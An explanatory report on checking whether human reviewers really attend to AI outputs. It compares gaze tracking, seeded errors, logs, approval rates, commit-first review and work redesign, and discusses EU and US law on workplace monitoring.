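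*GAZEAIDE* (Albarazi, Zakharov and colleagues, 2026) describes a research prototype, made at the software company JetBrains, that uses a webcam to record which lines of code a developer looks at and for how long, including code written by AI. It also records the developer's conversations with an AI assistant. The researchers describe the records as estimates of exposure, not of understanding, and haven't yet evaluated how accurately the tool matches gaze to lines during natural reading. Chiasm's errors of several lines suggest that many of those matches would be wrong with a webcam. The tool is meant to supply context when a developer asks an AI assistant a question, and it doesn't assess whether a review was adequate.

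People who rate AI answers for use in training also review AI outputs. In *Seeing Eye to AI*, Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (2025) used gaze data to improve reward models, which learn to predict which answers people prefer. They generated the gaze data with another model, which predicted how people would read the text, rather than by tracking raters. They explain that real gaze data are hard to obtain because of the cost and precision of the equipment and privacy concerns.

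The radiology studies of AI-assisted reading described earlier recorded gaze for research and did not use it to approve or hold back diagnoses. Gaube and colleagues list dashboards, warning systems and audit logs as examples of technology that supports oversight, but not gaze checks. None of these systems or proposals verifies that a person has attended to an AI output before approving it. Employers could still be running such checks without publishing anything about them.

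### Building a check from the driving rules

Suppose a reviewer has to approve a 400-word AI summary shown on screen next to its source. A gaze check could use the same parts as a driver monitoring system, though most would need changing: attentive zones, a timer, a rule for short looks, a "cannot tell" state and a response to inattention.

The summary and the source should be separate zones with separate requirements. If the software added up the time spent on both, a reviewer could pass the check by reading the summary twice.

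The timer should count the time a reviewer spends looking at the material. A driver monitor counts time spent looking away because the danger grows with every second, but a reviewer can look away as often as they like if they eventually read the item. The timer also doesn't need a reset rule, because someone who takes a phone call halfway through has still read the first half. After a long interruption, though, they may need to start again.

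A minimum reading time can be set from the length of the text. By a common estimate, adults read English silently at an average of 238 words a minute, so a 400-word summary takes about 100 seconds. Many people read faster than average, so the minimum should be lower. A minimum of 40 seconds, or 600 words a minute, would flag only people who almost certainly didn't read the whole summary, but it would miss many who skimmed it.

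Basing the required reading time on word count doesn't work for the source document. A 50-page contract with 500 words a page would take an hour and three quarters to read, and the summary is meant to save the reviewer that time. The software could instead require the reviewer to look at the passages the summary relies on, if the AI system cites them, but that would not help with a clause that the summary leaves out.

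Very short looks should not count towards the total. Ford's system accepted a 0.2-second look at the road, but a reviewer reading 238 words a minute would read only about one word in that time. Requiring each look to last at least a second or two would exclude stray glances and some of the tracker's errors.

The "cannot tell" state can follow from simple arithmetic. The software adds up the time it saw the reviewer looking at the summary and, separately, the time for which it had no reliable estimate. With a minimum of 40 seconds, there are three possible results:

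- If the observed time is at least 40 seconds, the reviewer passes.
- If the observed and unknown time together come to less than 40 seconds, the software flags the review.
- In any other case, it records that it cannot tell.

Say the item was open for 90 seconds. The camera recorded the reviewer looking at the summary for 35 seconds and elsewhere for 30, and couldn't track their eyes for the other 25. They looked at the summary for between 35 and 60 seconds, so the software can't determine whether they reached the minimum.

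Review software can respond to a failed gaze check more gently than a car does, and more effectively, because it can hold the approval until the reviewer has gone back to the item, whereas a car keeps moving while it warns its driver. The software could first point out which window the reviewer appears not to have looked at. A reviewer who had read the source on paper could say so, and the record would show that gaze had not verified the review. The record should show the same when the software can't tell whether the reviewer looked, and another kind of check could perhaps replace gaze. Urgent work needs an override, because delaying a report of a suspected brain haemorrhage could do more harm than an unverified approval.

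Reviewers would learn the gaze check's rules, just as the drivers in the Tesla study learned how long they could ignore the steering wheel. If the approval button always becomes available after 40 seconds of looking, people in a hurry will look at the summary for 40 seconds while thinking about something else. Hiding the time requirement would only delay this. The air traffic prototype suggests a partial solution, in which looking at an item clears its reminder but the item stays open until the reviewer does something that shows they dealt with it.

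The record should also include the exact text on the screen at the time, as Albarazi and colleagues do for code. AI outputs can change between versions, so a record that someone looked at "the summary" is of little use if nobody knows which version they saw.

### How many flags would be wrong?

Suppose reviewers carry out 200 reviews and are inattentive in ten of them. If a gaze check flags 90% of the inattentive reviews and wrongly flags 5% of the attentive ones, it will produce nine correct flags (90% of 10) and nine or ten false ones (5% of 190). About half of the flags will be wrong, even though both rates sound good, because there are 19 times as many attentive reviews as inattentive ones.

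The balance depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Inattentive reviews out of 200 | Detected | Attentive reviews wrongly flagged | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 5% | 9 | 9.5 | 49% |
| 50 | 90% | 5% | 45 | 7.5 | 86% |
| 10 | 90% | 1% | 9 | 1.9 | 83% |
| 10 | 40% | 5% | 4 | 9.5 | 30% |

These rates are invented, since nobody seems to have measured them for reviewers of AI. The last row may be the most realistic if "inattentive" means that the reviewer didn't properly check the output. In the earlier example, even a perfect gaze tracker could have flagged only 20 of the 50 unchecked outputs, or 40%.

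False flags would probably also fall unevenly across reviewers. Chiasm was less accurate for people who wore glasses and for those whose eyes were less open, and such errors recur with the same person. If ten attentive people each did 19 of the 190 attentive reviews, and all the false flags were split evenly between two of them, each would be flagged on about a quarter of their reviews, which would look like persistent neglect to a supervisor.

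Whether this error rate is acceptable depends on what happens after a flag. If the reviewer only has to go back to the item for 30 seconds, ten false flags add five minutes over 200 reviews. If each flag goes on the reviewer's personnel file, about half of the entries will be wrong.

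## Which other checks show that a reviewer is paying attention?

One check is to place known mistakes, called seeded errors, among the real items. A reviewer who catches one has almost certainly looked at it, noticed it and judged it correctly, while a gaze check shows only that they looked. But it can take months of seeded errors to score one reviewer reliably, and a reviewer may catch planted mistakes yet miss real ones of another kind. Time logs and approval rates are easier to collect, but reviewers can pass those checks much more easily without reading anything.

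### Seeded errors at the airport

Airport security screeners inspect X-ray images of passengers' bags. Many airports use threat image projection, in which software adds a pre-recorded image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray of a real bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether the software planted it. If so, the screener inspects the bag again without the planted image.

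Airports typically insert fake threats into the X-ray images of 1–4% of bags, according to *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues. The EU requires extra training for screeners whose catch rate falls below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise screeners based on their scores.

Buser and colleagues tested whether screeners' scores on planted images predict how well they find real prohibited items. Their data covered 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. For 474 of the screeners, they also had the results of about 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who caught a higher share of the planted images were more likely to find the real items. An earlier study by Mitroff and others had found a modest correlation in one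 dataset and none in another.

Planted images don't always look real. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had screeners rate 600 of them. The screeners judged that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners could therefore learn to spot fakes instead of threats, though the effect seems small. In a follow-up with 83 screeners, *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, the same researchers (2025) found that threats lying at an odd angle to the rest of the bag were easier to detect. They estimated that without this flaw the airport's miss rate would rise from 11.7% to 12.8%.

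### How many seeded errors are enough?

Suppose a reviewer catches 18 of 20 seeded errors. The observed catch rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 97%. A colleague who catches 14 of 20 has an interval of 48% to 85%, so the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

The next table shows how the interval narrows with more seeded errors. It uses the Wilson method, a standard formula for proportions, and assumes a reviewer who handles 30 items a day, 3% of which contain a seeded error.

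| Seeded errors | Caught | 95% interval | Working days needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 70% to 97% | 22 |
| 100 | 90 | 83% to 94% | 111 |
| 400 | 360 | 87% to 93% | 444 |

The airport data point to similar numbers. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 planted images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, provided that the images were hard enough for screeners to miss more than a tenth of them. At that reliability, 70% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between people and the rest is chance. They consider this enough for a first indication, but recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, when a score has consequences for the person. They also found that reliability grew as a standard formula predicts:

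new reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the current reliability and k is how many times longer the test becomes. If 100 images give a reliability of 0.7, reaching 0.8 takes about 170 images and reaching 0.9 takes about 390. Our reviewer would need well over a year to see that many.

An employer could instead plant errors in 10% of items and reach 100 errors in 33 days, but reviewers would spend a tenth of their time on planted mistakes. Pooling results across reviewers takes less of their time. Ten reviewers with 20 planted errors each provide 200 results, which is enough for a useful estimate of the team's catch rate but not enough to identify its weakest member.

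Someone also has to collect the results. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, reported in 2016 that airports had not sent complete results to the national database, partly because of incompatible software. GAO said this limited how the data could be used to improve screeners' training.

### Rare errors are easy to miss

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and others in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

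People seem to miss rare targets mainly because they become less willing to report them. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded much stronger evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other things did not reliably change. Radiologists and security officers did not differ reliably from novices. Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts in willingness to report, so the average shift may be exaggerated.

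A better AI system could therefore make its reviewers worse at catching the errors that remain. Suppose a system's errors fall from 100 to 10 per 1,000 outputs and the reviewer's miss rate doubles from 15% to 30%. Fewer errors would get through, three instead of 15, but the reviewer would catch only seven instead of 85.

Seeded errors can partly counteract this by making errors more common. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to search screens full of letters for rare targets. In some blocks, they added 50 screens that always contained a target and told the students afterwards where it was. In an experiment with 32 people, the catch rate on the ordinary screens rose from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant change in false alarms.

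The benefit was limited to targets like the seeded ones. In another experiment, people searched for either a T or an O. When every seeded target was the same letter, they got no better at finding the other. If every seeded error is a wrong dose, a reviewer may likewise get better at checking doses but no better at noticing the wrong patient's name. This matters more as AI improves and real errors become rarer. If a system makes one error per 1,000 outputs and 3% of outputs contain a seeded error, reviewers see 30 seeded errors for every real one, so the seeded errors largely determine what they learn to look for.

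Feedback can help or hurt. Caruso and colleagues found that people became even more reluctant to report rare targets when they got feedback after every item, probably because most of it confirmed that nothing was there. Becker and colleagues gave feedback only on seeded screens and recommend this, especially after misses. This suggests telling reviewers which seeded errors they missed, but not confirming every correct approval.

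Other results are less encouraging. Wolfe and others tried seven remedies for missed rare targets. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, and they also raised false alarms. In a breast-screening task, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen. Employers who use seeded errors should also count wrongly rejected outputs, since a reviewer who rejects everything catches every seeded error.

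### Did not look, or looked and missed?

A missed seeded error doesn't show why the reviewer missed it. Gaze data can help explain the miss because the software records exactly where it put the error, and so where the reviewer should have looked.

Becker and colleagues tracked eye movements in the experiment with 32 people, so they could separate the two kinds of miss. The last row below is what remains after subtracting the other two rows.

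| Ordinary screens with a target | Without seeded screens | With seeded screens |
|---|---|---|
| Caught | 68.0% | 75.6% |
| Missed, never looked at the target | 17.8% | 12.5% |
| Missed after looking at the target | 14.2% | 11.9% |

Without seeded screens, people had never looked at the target in more than half of the misses. Seeding significantly reduced those misses but had no significant effect on misses where people had looked at the target. The catch rate alone would not have shown which kind of miss had fallen.

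Gaze tracking could distinguish even more finely between the reasons a reviewer misses an error. Suppose software plants a wrong dose in an AI-written discharge letter, and the correct dose is in the patient's prescription. A reviewer who never looked at the dose may have been rushed or tired, or the layout may have hidden it. One who looked at the dose but not the prescription didn't verify it. One who looked at both and still approved the letter may need training, or may have deferred to the AI. The same method works for omissions, because software that deletes a clause from a contract summary can record where the clause appears in the contract.

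Becker and colleagues used a headrest and checked the eye tracker's accuracy before every screen. Trackers at ordinary desks would be less precise, so some apparent misses would have to count as "cannot tell".

Gaze data may be more useful for diagnosing misses afterwards than for preventing them. Becker and colleagues describe two earlier studies in which an eye tracker showed people which parts of the screen they had not yet looked at. This did not make them search more thoroughly or miss fewer rare targets. Review software that points out an unread window might do better, since skipping a whole document is a bigger lapse than skipping one letter among many, but these results are a reason not to expect much.

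### Time and interaction logs

Review software can record how long an item was open and whether the reviewer scrolled through it, searched it or opened its source. This needs no camera and costs little. As with gaze, these records are better evidence of inattention than of attention. A reviewer who approves a 400-word summary after five seconds hasn't read it, but having it open for ten minutes doesn't prove that they read it, since they may have been away from the desk.

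Even accurate measures of how long people search and how much they look at can fail to show how well they search. In the eye-tracking experiment, participants took about seven seconds to decide that a screen had no target, with or without seeded screens. They also looked at about the same number of letters, 16 or 17 out of 24. Yet they caught more targets with seeding, apparently because they looked first at the letters most like the seeded targets.

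Forcing people to slow down isn't a reliable remedy either. Becker and colleagues cite an experiment by Wolfe and others in which people still missed rare targets more often than common ones, even when they had to wait before responding.

A log of specific actions is more informative than a timer. A reviewer who never opened the source document can't have compared the AI's summary with it, unless they already knew the source or had another copy. But a reviewer can open a document and scroll to the end in a few seconds without reading it.

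### Approval and override rates

A reviewer's approval rate is the share of AI outputs they accept, and their override rate is the share they change or reject. Managers can usually calculate both from existing records, but neither shows whether the reviewer rejected the right outputs.

Suppose an AI system makes 30 errors in 1,000 outputs. A perfect reviewer rejects those 30 and has an approval rate of 97%. A reviewer who rejects 30 outputs at random has the same approval rate but catches only about one error.

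A long run of approvals can be a warning sign. If 3% of outputs are wrong and errors are independent, the chance that 100 outputs contain none is about 5%, so someone who approves 100 in a row has probably missed an error. But this check works only if the manager knows the system's error rate for that kind of item. AI coding agents, which write and run software, may ask a developer to approve each command. If most commands are harmless, careful and careless developers will both approve nearly all of them.

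Setting a target for overrides would make the measure worse, because reviewers could meet it by rejecting correct outputs. Gaube and colleagues warn that human oversight can itself introduce errors. It is more useful to have a second expert examine a random sample of both approvals and overrides. This measures the quality of the decisions, but it takes expert time and, if errors are rare, requires a large sample to find any among the approvals.

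### Giving a reason

An employer can also require reviewers to explain each approval. A good explanation is evidence of judgment, and neither gaze nor time spent on the review can provide that evidence. But a reviewer can paste in a stock phrase that fits almost any item, such as "checked against source, no issues", or ask another AI system to write something more convincing.

The wording of the question may matter. People tend to miss more targets when targets are rare, but Becker and colleagues describe a study by Taylor and others in which this effect disappeared when people had to pick the item that most resembled the target, instead of saying whether a target was present. The extra misses returned when Gillies and Kosovicheva added a second question about whether the chosen item really was a target.

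Reviewers could similarly be required to name the claim most likely to be wrong and the passage they checked it against. That would direct them to specific evidence, and someone else could verify the answer. However, the letter experiments suggest that reviewers may find the doubtful claim and still approve it. Writing the answer also takes time on every item, though most have nothing wrong.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

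In a commit-first review, the reviewer records a judgment before seeing the AI's. The reviewer has to examine the evidence because there is no answer to copy yet. This might have prevented some of the errors in the mammogram study described earlier, where radiologists saw the AI's supposed rating while forming their own.

The method also lets a supervisor compare each reviewer's decisions before and after the AI's advice, as in the study of intensive-care doctors, to see how much the advice changed them. If the right answer later becomes known, the supervisor can count how often a reviewer abandoned a correct judgment for the AI's wrong one. This count is close to a direct measure of automation bias, but the method doesn't stop reviewers from switching.

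Commit-first review is weakest when one answer is nearly always right. If 97% of scans are normal, a reviewer who enters "normal" every time without looking will be right 97% of the time. The method works better when there are many possible answers, as with a dose or a diagnosis.

It also removes much of the time saved by using AI. Hiding the AI's answer on only one item in ten would take less time, but reviewers would know which items those were, so the results would measure how well they judge those items, not whether they pay attention to the other nine. For long documents, a reviewer could write something shorter than a full answer. Before seeing a contract summary, they might list the clauses it must mention, which would help them notice if one were missing.

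### Keeping the reviewer engaged by design

All the checks so far test whether someone is paying attention to a task that allows inattention. The NTSB argues that instructions and warnings not to disengage have limited effect, and that designing automation to keep the driver engaged is "a stronger approach".

Its example is shared steering, in which the automation stays on when the driver steers, as in BlueCruise. Some of these systems yield to light pressure on the wheel and so follow the centre of the lane less precisely. The driver notices the car wandering slightly, relies on the system less and stays more involved. The NTSB also cites research in which later systems that steered for longer without interruption led to considerably more distraction than earlier ones from the same carmaker. These findings are about drivers' engagement, not crash rates.

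Shared steering helps only when drivers must keep their hands on the wheel. Neither driver in the 2024 crashes was using the feature as intended. One wasn't touching the wheel, and the other appeared to be resting her forearms on it.

The closest equivalent for a reviewer is a task they can't finish without adding something themselves. An AI system could draft a discharge letter but leave the doses blank for the doctor to fill in from the prescription, or set out the evidence on a job applicant and leave the recruiter to write the conclusion. Commit-first review is another example, since it is part of the work as well as a check on it. These designs also give reviewers practice. Gaube and colleagues warn that relying on AI can erode the expertise people need to oversee it.

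Deliberately making the AI's drafts rougher would imitate shared steering more closely than seeding errors does, but it would be less safe, because a mistake left in a letter might reach the patient, whereas a car can drift a few inches within its lane without harm. Seeded errors also remind reviewers that the system is fallible, and the software can remove them before the output takes effect.

Even with engagement by design, a doctor who fills in the doses carefully may pay less attention to the rest of the letter, and may copy a dose wrongly. A button that accepts a suggested value for every blank would turn the task back into one-click approval, just as hands-free driving removes the benefit of shared steering.

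### The checks compared

| Check | What it detects | What it misses | Cost | How someone can satisfy it without real attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze check | Whether the reviewer looked at the output and its source | Noticing and judgment | A camera or tracker, calibration, false flags | Looking at the text while thinking of something else |
| Seeded errors | Whether the reviewer catches known kinds of error | Other kinds of error; the reason for a miss | Making realistic errors, removing them afterwards, months of data per person | Learning what planted errors look like, or rejecting too much |
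| Seeded errors with gaze | Also whether a miss came from not looking | Other kinds of error; why someone looked and still missed | Both of the above | As for seeded errors |
| Time log | Approvals too fast for reading | What the reviewer did with the time | Very low | Leaving the item open |
| Interaction log | Sources the reviewer never opened | Whether they read what they opened | Low | Clicking and scrolling |
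| Approval and override rates | Reviewers who almost never, or very often, reject outputs | Whether they rejected the right ones | Very low; higher with expert audits | Rejecting a few outputs at random |
| Required reasons | Whether the reviewer can point to evidence | Errors outside the stated reason | Writing time on every item | Reusing a stock answer or having AI write one |
| Commit-first review | Independent judgment, and how far the AI changes it | Errors the reviewer would also make | Much of the time that AI saves | Entering the most common answer |
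| Engagement by design | Problems in the part left to the reviewer | Problems in the finished parts | Redesigned work and some lost speed | Accepting default values or filling blanks mechanically |

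## What do gaze checks cost the people watched, and what does the law allow?

A gaze check keeps a camera pointed at someone's face while they work. EU law allows this in cars if the system doesn't identify the driver and keeps only the data it needs. An employer checking reviewers, however, would usually want a record of a named person that a manager or auditor can read later. EU law doesn't rule out such records, but it will probably class most of these checks as high-risk from December 2027, and it already bans most software that infers workers' emotions.

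### What a car may keep

The European Commission's rules for distraction warnings let a car use a camera but forbid the system to identify the person it films. The system may continuously record and retain only what it needs to function, and it must operate as a closed loop. The car can estimate the driver's gaze, time how long they look away, sound a warning and discard the images without anyone else learning where the driver was looking. Drivers can also switch the warnings off until they next start the car.

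Discarding the data also has a drawback, because it removes evidence that crash investigators may need. Without the gaze data saved by the Fords that crashed in 2024, the NTSB couldn't have shown that both drivers had passed the gaze check.

Future cars may also measure more than gaze. The European Commission plans to adopt further requirements by July 2027 and is studying topics including cognitive distraction, in which a driver may be looking at the road but thinking about something else.

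Gaze checks at a desk are usually meant to produce a record that links a person's account to an item and a time. An auditor may want that record years later. Reviewers can't switch the check off if the approval button depends on it. If they work from home, the webcam also films the room and anyone who walks through it. Reviewers who know that software is tracking their gaze may keep their eyes on the text even when they would think better looking out of the window.

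### Data protection at work

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any gaze record that an employer can link to a person, so the employer needs a legal basis for collecting it. Consent seldom qualifies, because employees can't easily refuse their employer. A private employer would more likely rely on its "legitimate interests", which requires it to weigh its need for the data against the effect on workers and consider whether a less intrusive method would be enough.

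That last question is hard to answer in favor of gaze checks. An interaction log can show without a camera that a reviewer never opened the source document, and seeded errors give better evidence of judgment. An employer would have to explain what gaze adds, and would probably have to complete a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks, before starting.

The GDPR gives biometric data extra protection only when someone uses them to identify a person uniquely. The AI Act's definition of biometric data has no such condition, and *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* list eye tracking as a kind of behavioural biometrics. The same gaze recording could therefore be biometric data under the AI Act and ordinary personal data under the GDPR. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* criticises this split because, according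 to the AI Act's preamble, its definition should be read in the light of the GDPR's.

Ordinary personal data still have considerable protection. The Future of Privacy Forum describes a 2022 case in which Budapest Bank used AI to analyse emotions in the voices of customers and staff. The Hungarian data protection authority ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions, although it didn't classify the voice data as biometric. The authority also held that the bank should have weighed employees' interests separately, because their subordinate position makes them vulnerable.

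### Is attention an emotion?

Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions from biometric data at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers a gaze check only if attention counts as an emotion, and official sources are inconsistent on this.

The European Commission's guidelines allow a university to track where students look during an online exam, for instance to detect forbidden notes, because this doesn't infer emotion. But they treat it as banned to use emotion recognition to infer students' "interest and attention". *Prohibited practices*, a summary based on those guidelines by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, describes the ban more broadly, with examples that include any AI system "that monitors the attention of students and/or teachers". Teachers are employees, so on that reading an employer would have reason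 to worry about monitoring reviewers' attention too.

The Commission's version fits the wording of the law better, since the ban names emotions and knowing where someone's eyes point doesn't reveal one. However, the guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. Until it does, it matters a great deal whether the software reports behaviour or emotions. "The source window was in view for 40 seconds, and the reviewer looked at it for 12" describes behaviour, while "The reviewer was bored" describes an emotion, even if both come from the same camera. Some vendors already blur this difference. According to Privacy International's *Studying under Surveillance*, they claim that education software now in use can detect inattention from eye movements.

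The safety exception would help few employers. The Future of Privacy Forum explains that the Commission limits it to protecting life and health, which excludes fraud prevention. A hospital might use it for people who check AI-written prescriptions, but a bank could hardly use it for people who check loan decisions.

### When a gaze check is high-risk

Annex III of the AI Act lists monitoring and evaluating workers' performance and behaviour as a high-risk use of AI. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret this broadly. Either monitoring or evaluating is enough, even if the results don't affect pay. "Performance" includes the quality of work, and "behaviour" includes following workplace rules. A system that shows a manager which reviewers skipped the source document would easily fit this description.

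The draft excludes some systems that resemble gaze checks. It excludes systems that support workers in their tasks without pressing them to produce more, and that report possible problems only to the worker. It also excludes systems that serve purely medical or safety purposes, or that exist only to meet an outside legal duty. An employer might argue that its gaze check falls under the last exclusion because the AI Act requires human oversight. That argument would be weak, because the Commission's example is logging transactions to comply with financial market rules, whereas the Act doesn't require anyone to record gaze. It would fail altogether if the employer also used the data in appraisals.

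The table applies the two sets of Commission guidelines to four possible designs. The answers are likely readings, and a court could disagree.

| Design | Ban on inferring emotions | High-risk under Annex III |
|---|---|---|
| Tells only the reviewer which window they seem to have skipped | Probably not covered | Probably not |
| Gives a manager each reviewer's looking times | Probably not covered | Yes |
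| Records gaze purely for patient safety, never for appraisal | Probably not covered | Probably not |
| Rates how bored or interested each reviewer is | Banned, unless for medical or safety reasons | Yes, where an exception makes it legal |

The first design works like the closed loop in a car. It could help a reviewer who has overlooked a document, but it gives the employer no evidence that anyone paid attention. A compromise would be to unlock the approval button only after the reviewer has looked at both windows, and then delete the gaze data. The employer would know that every approved output had passed the check without keeping gaze records on any reviewer. The draft doesn't discuss such a design, so its status is uncertain.

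Having a person look at the flags does not alone exempt employers from the high-risk rules. The Act exempts some systems that do minor or preparatory tasks, but not if they profile people. According to Faegre Drinker (2026), profiling includes automated evaluation of someone's work performance, reliability or behaviour, which would include a reviewer's attention score.

Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that the rules for employment, originally due on 2 August 2026, are among those postponed to December 2027. The preamble of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the late arrival of technical standards for complying with the rules as one reason for the delay. The guidelines on what counts as high-risk may also change. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high-risk classification 2026* reports that the Commission intends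 to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

### Who oversees the gaze check?

A high-risk gaze check would need human oversight under Article 14. The supervisor who checked its flags would also be reviewing AI outputs, and could develop the same automation bias as the people they supervise. Accepting every flag would be a serious mistake if about half are wrong, as in the earlier example.

Letting flagged reviewers respond and having someone else audit a sample of flags would be more useful than checking the supervisor's gaze too, which would only move the problem up a level. But an auditor needs the images or gaze data behind a flag to check it, so these audits would require keeping more data about reviewers.

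### The position in the United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR and no federal ban on inferring emotions at work. Employers can monitor staff on company equipment fairly freely, although some states, including New York, require notice before they monitor electronic communications. Illinois requires companies to get a written release before collecting a scan of someone's face geometry, but an employer can make signing it a condition of the job. It is disputed whether the Illinois law covers software that maps a face without identifying anyone.

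### What exam supervision has shown

Universities have more experience than employers with software that flags where people look while working at a desk. During the Covid-19 pandemic, many adopted remote exam software that records students through their webcams and flags possible signs of cheating, such as repeatedly looking away from the screen.

There is little evidence that the flags find cheats. Bergmans and others at the University of Twente in the Netherlands had 30 students take a test under the supervision program Proctorio, after asking six of them to cheat. The software flagged none of the six, and a person who checked the recordings caught one. Six is a very small sample. A system that catches a third of all cheats would still miss all six about 9% of the time. But the result does rule out that such software catches nearly everyone.

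Errors also affect some students more than others. Yoder-Himes and others found that exam software used at a US university was more likely to flag students with darker skin for review. In *The Problems of Panoptic Invigilation Programs as Evidence of Cheating*, Fair argues that women, neurodivergent students and less affluent students are also more likely to face accusations, and questions whether eye movements are legitimate evidence of cheating. A student trying to remember a formula may look at the ceiling, and the camera can't distinguish that from reading notes on the wall.

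Courts have mostly ruled on other aspects of these systems:

- In 2020, a court in Amsterdam let the University of Amsterdam use Proctorio while the pandemic prevented ordinary exams.
- In 2022, a US federal court held that Cleveland State University had violated a student's constitutional rights by making him show his bedroom on camera before a test. The constitutional protection applies to public bodies, so a private employer wouldn't be bound by it.
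- In 2023, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which isn't a court, rejected a Black student's claim that exam software had discriminated against her by failing to detect her face. It did criticise her university for handling the complaint carelessly.

None of these rulings decided whether a gaze flag is good evidence of what someone was doing.

AI systems that detect cheating during exams are on the AI Act's high-risk list too, but the European Commission's draft would exempt a system used only to confirm a human supervisor's suspicion. The draft's example is a student who keeps looking away from the screen. The exemption seems too generous, because a supervisor who already suspects the student is unlikely to question a result that supports the suspicion. Reviewers would face the same risk if a manager who already doubted them used a gaze check to confirm those doubts.

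### Reviewers whose gaze doesn't fit the rule

A gaze check relies on people reading by pointing both eyes at the text. A blind reviewer who uses a screen reader, which speaks the text aloud, may never face the screen. Someone with low vision may magnify the page until a few words fill the display, so their gaze stays in one place while the text moves. Nystagmus causes repeated involuntary eye movements that a tracker could register as inattention. These reviewers can fail every check even when they examine the output thoroughly.

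EU and US law both require employers to make reasonable adjustments for disabled workers, unless the burden would be too great. Exempting someone from the gaze check is an obvious adjustment, but if everyone else has a gaze record, colleagues can infer from the missing one that the person probably has a disability. The GDPR gives health information special protection. The employer could avoid this disclosure by letting every reviewer choose between gaze and another check, such as seeded errors, without giving a reason. The seeded errors would also have to be accessible, since a mistake planted in a chart doesn't test the attention of someone whose screen reader can't describe the chart.

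### Who gets the blame?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, even though they had little control over it. A gaze record could make this worse for reviewers. Suppose a reviewer approves an AI-written letter that gives the wrong dose. They seem negligent if the record shows that they never looked at the dose, and incompetent if it shows that they did, although experts often look at an error without noticing it. The record also leaves out the employer's decision to give them so many letters.

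But the same record can also expose an unreasonable workload. For example, a reviewer with seven hours to check 280 summaries of 400 words each has 90 seconds per summary, while reading one at an average speed takes about 100 seconds, without opening the source. If the gaze data show that all ten people on a team skip most of the sources, the most likely explanation is that nobody has time to read them. A reviewer accused of carelessness could use those figures in their defence.

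This reply is right about what the data can show, but most of the calculation doesn't need a camera, because the number of items and the length of the shift are enough to prove that the job is impossible. Gaze data also show which parts people skip when they run out of time, which could help to redesign the work. The data protect an individual worker only if that worker can obtain them. The GDPR gives workers a right to a copy of their own data, but not to their colleagues' records, which they would need to show that everyone was skipping the same documents.

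It also matters who interprets the record. In the San Antonio crash, the gaze data showed that the driver had looked away for four of the last five seconds, and that Ford's rule had allowed it. Because the NTSB was independent of both the driver and Ford, it criticised both. An employer investigating its own reviewer has a reason to stop once it finds that the reviewer looked away, without examining whether its own rules allowed it.
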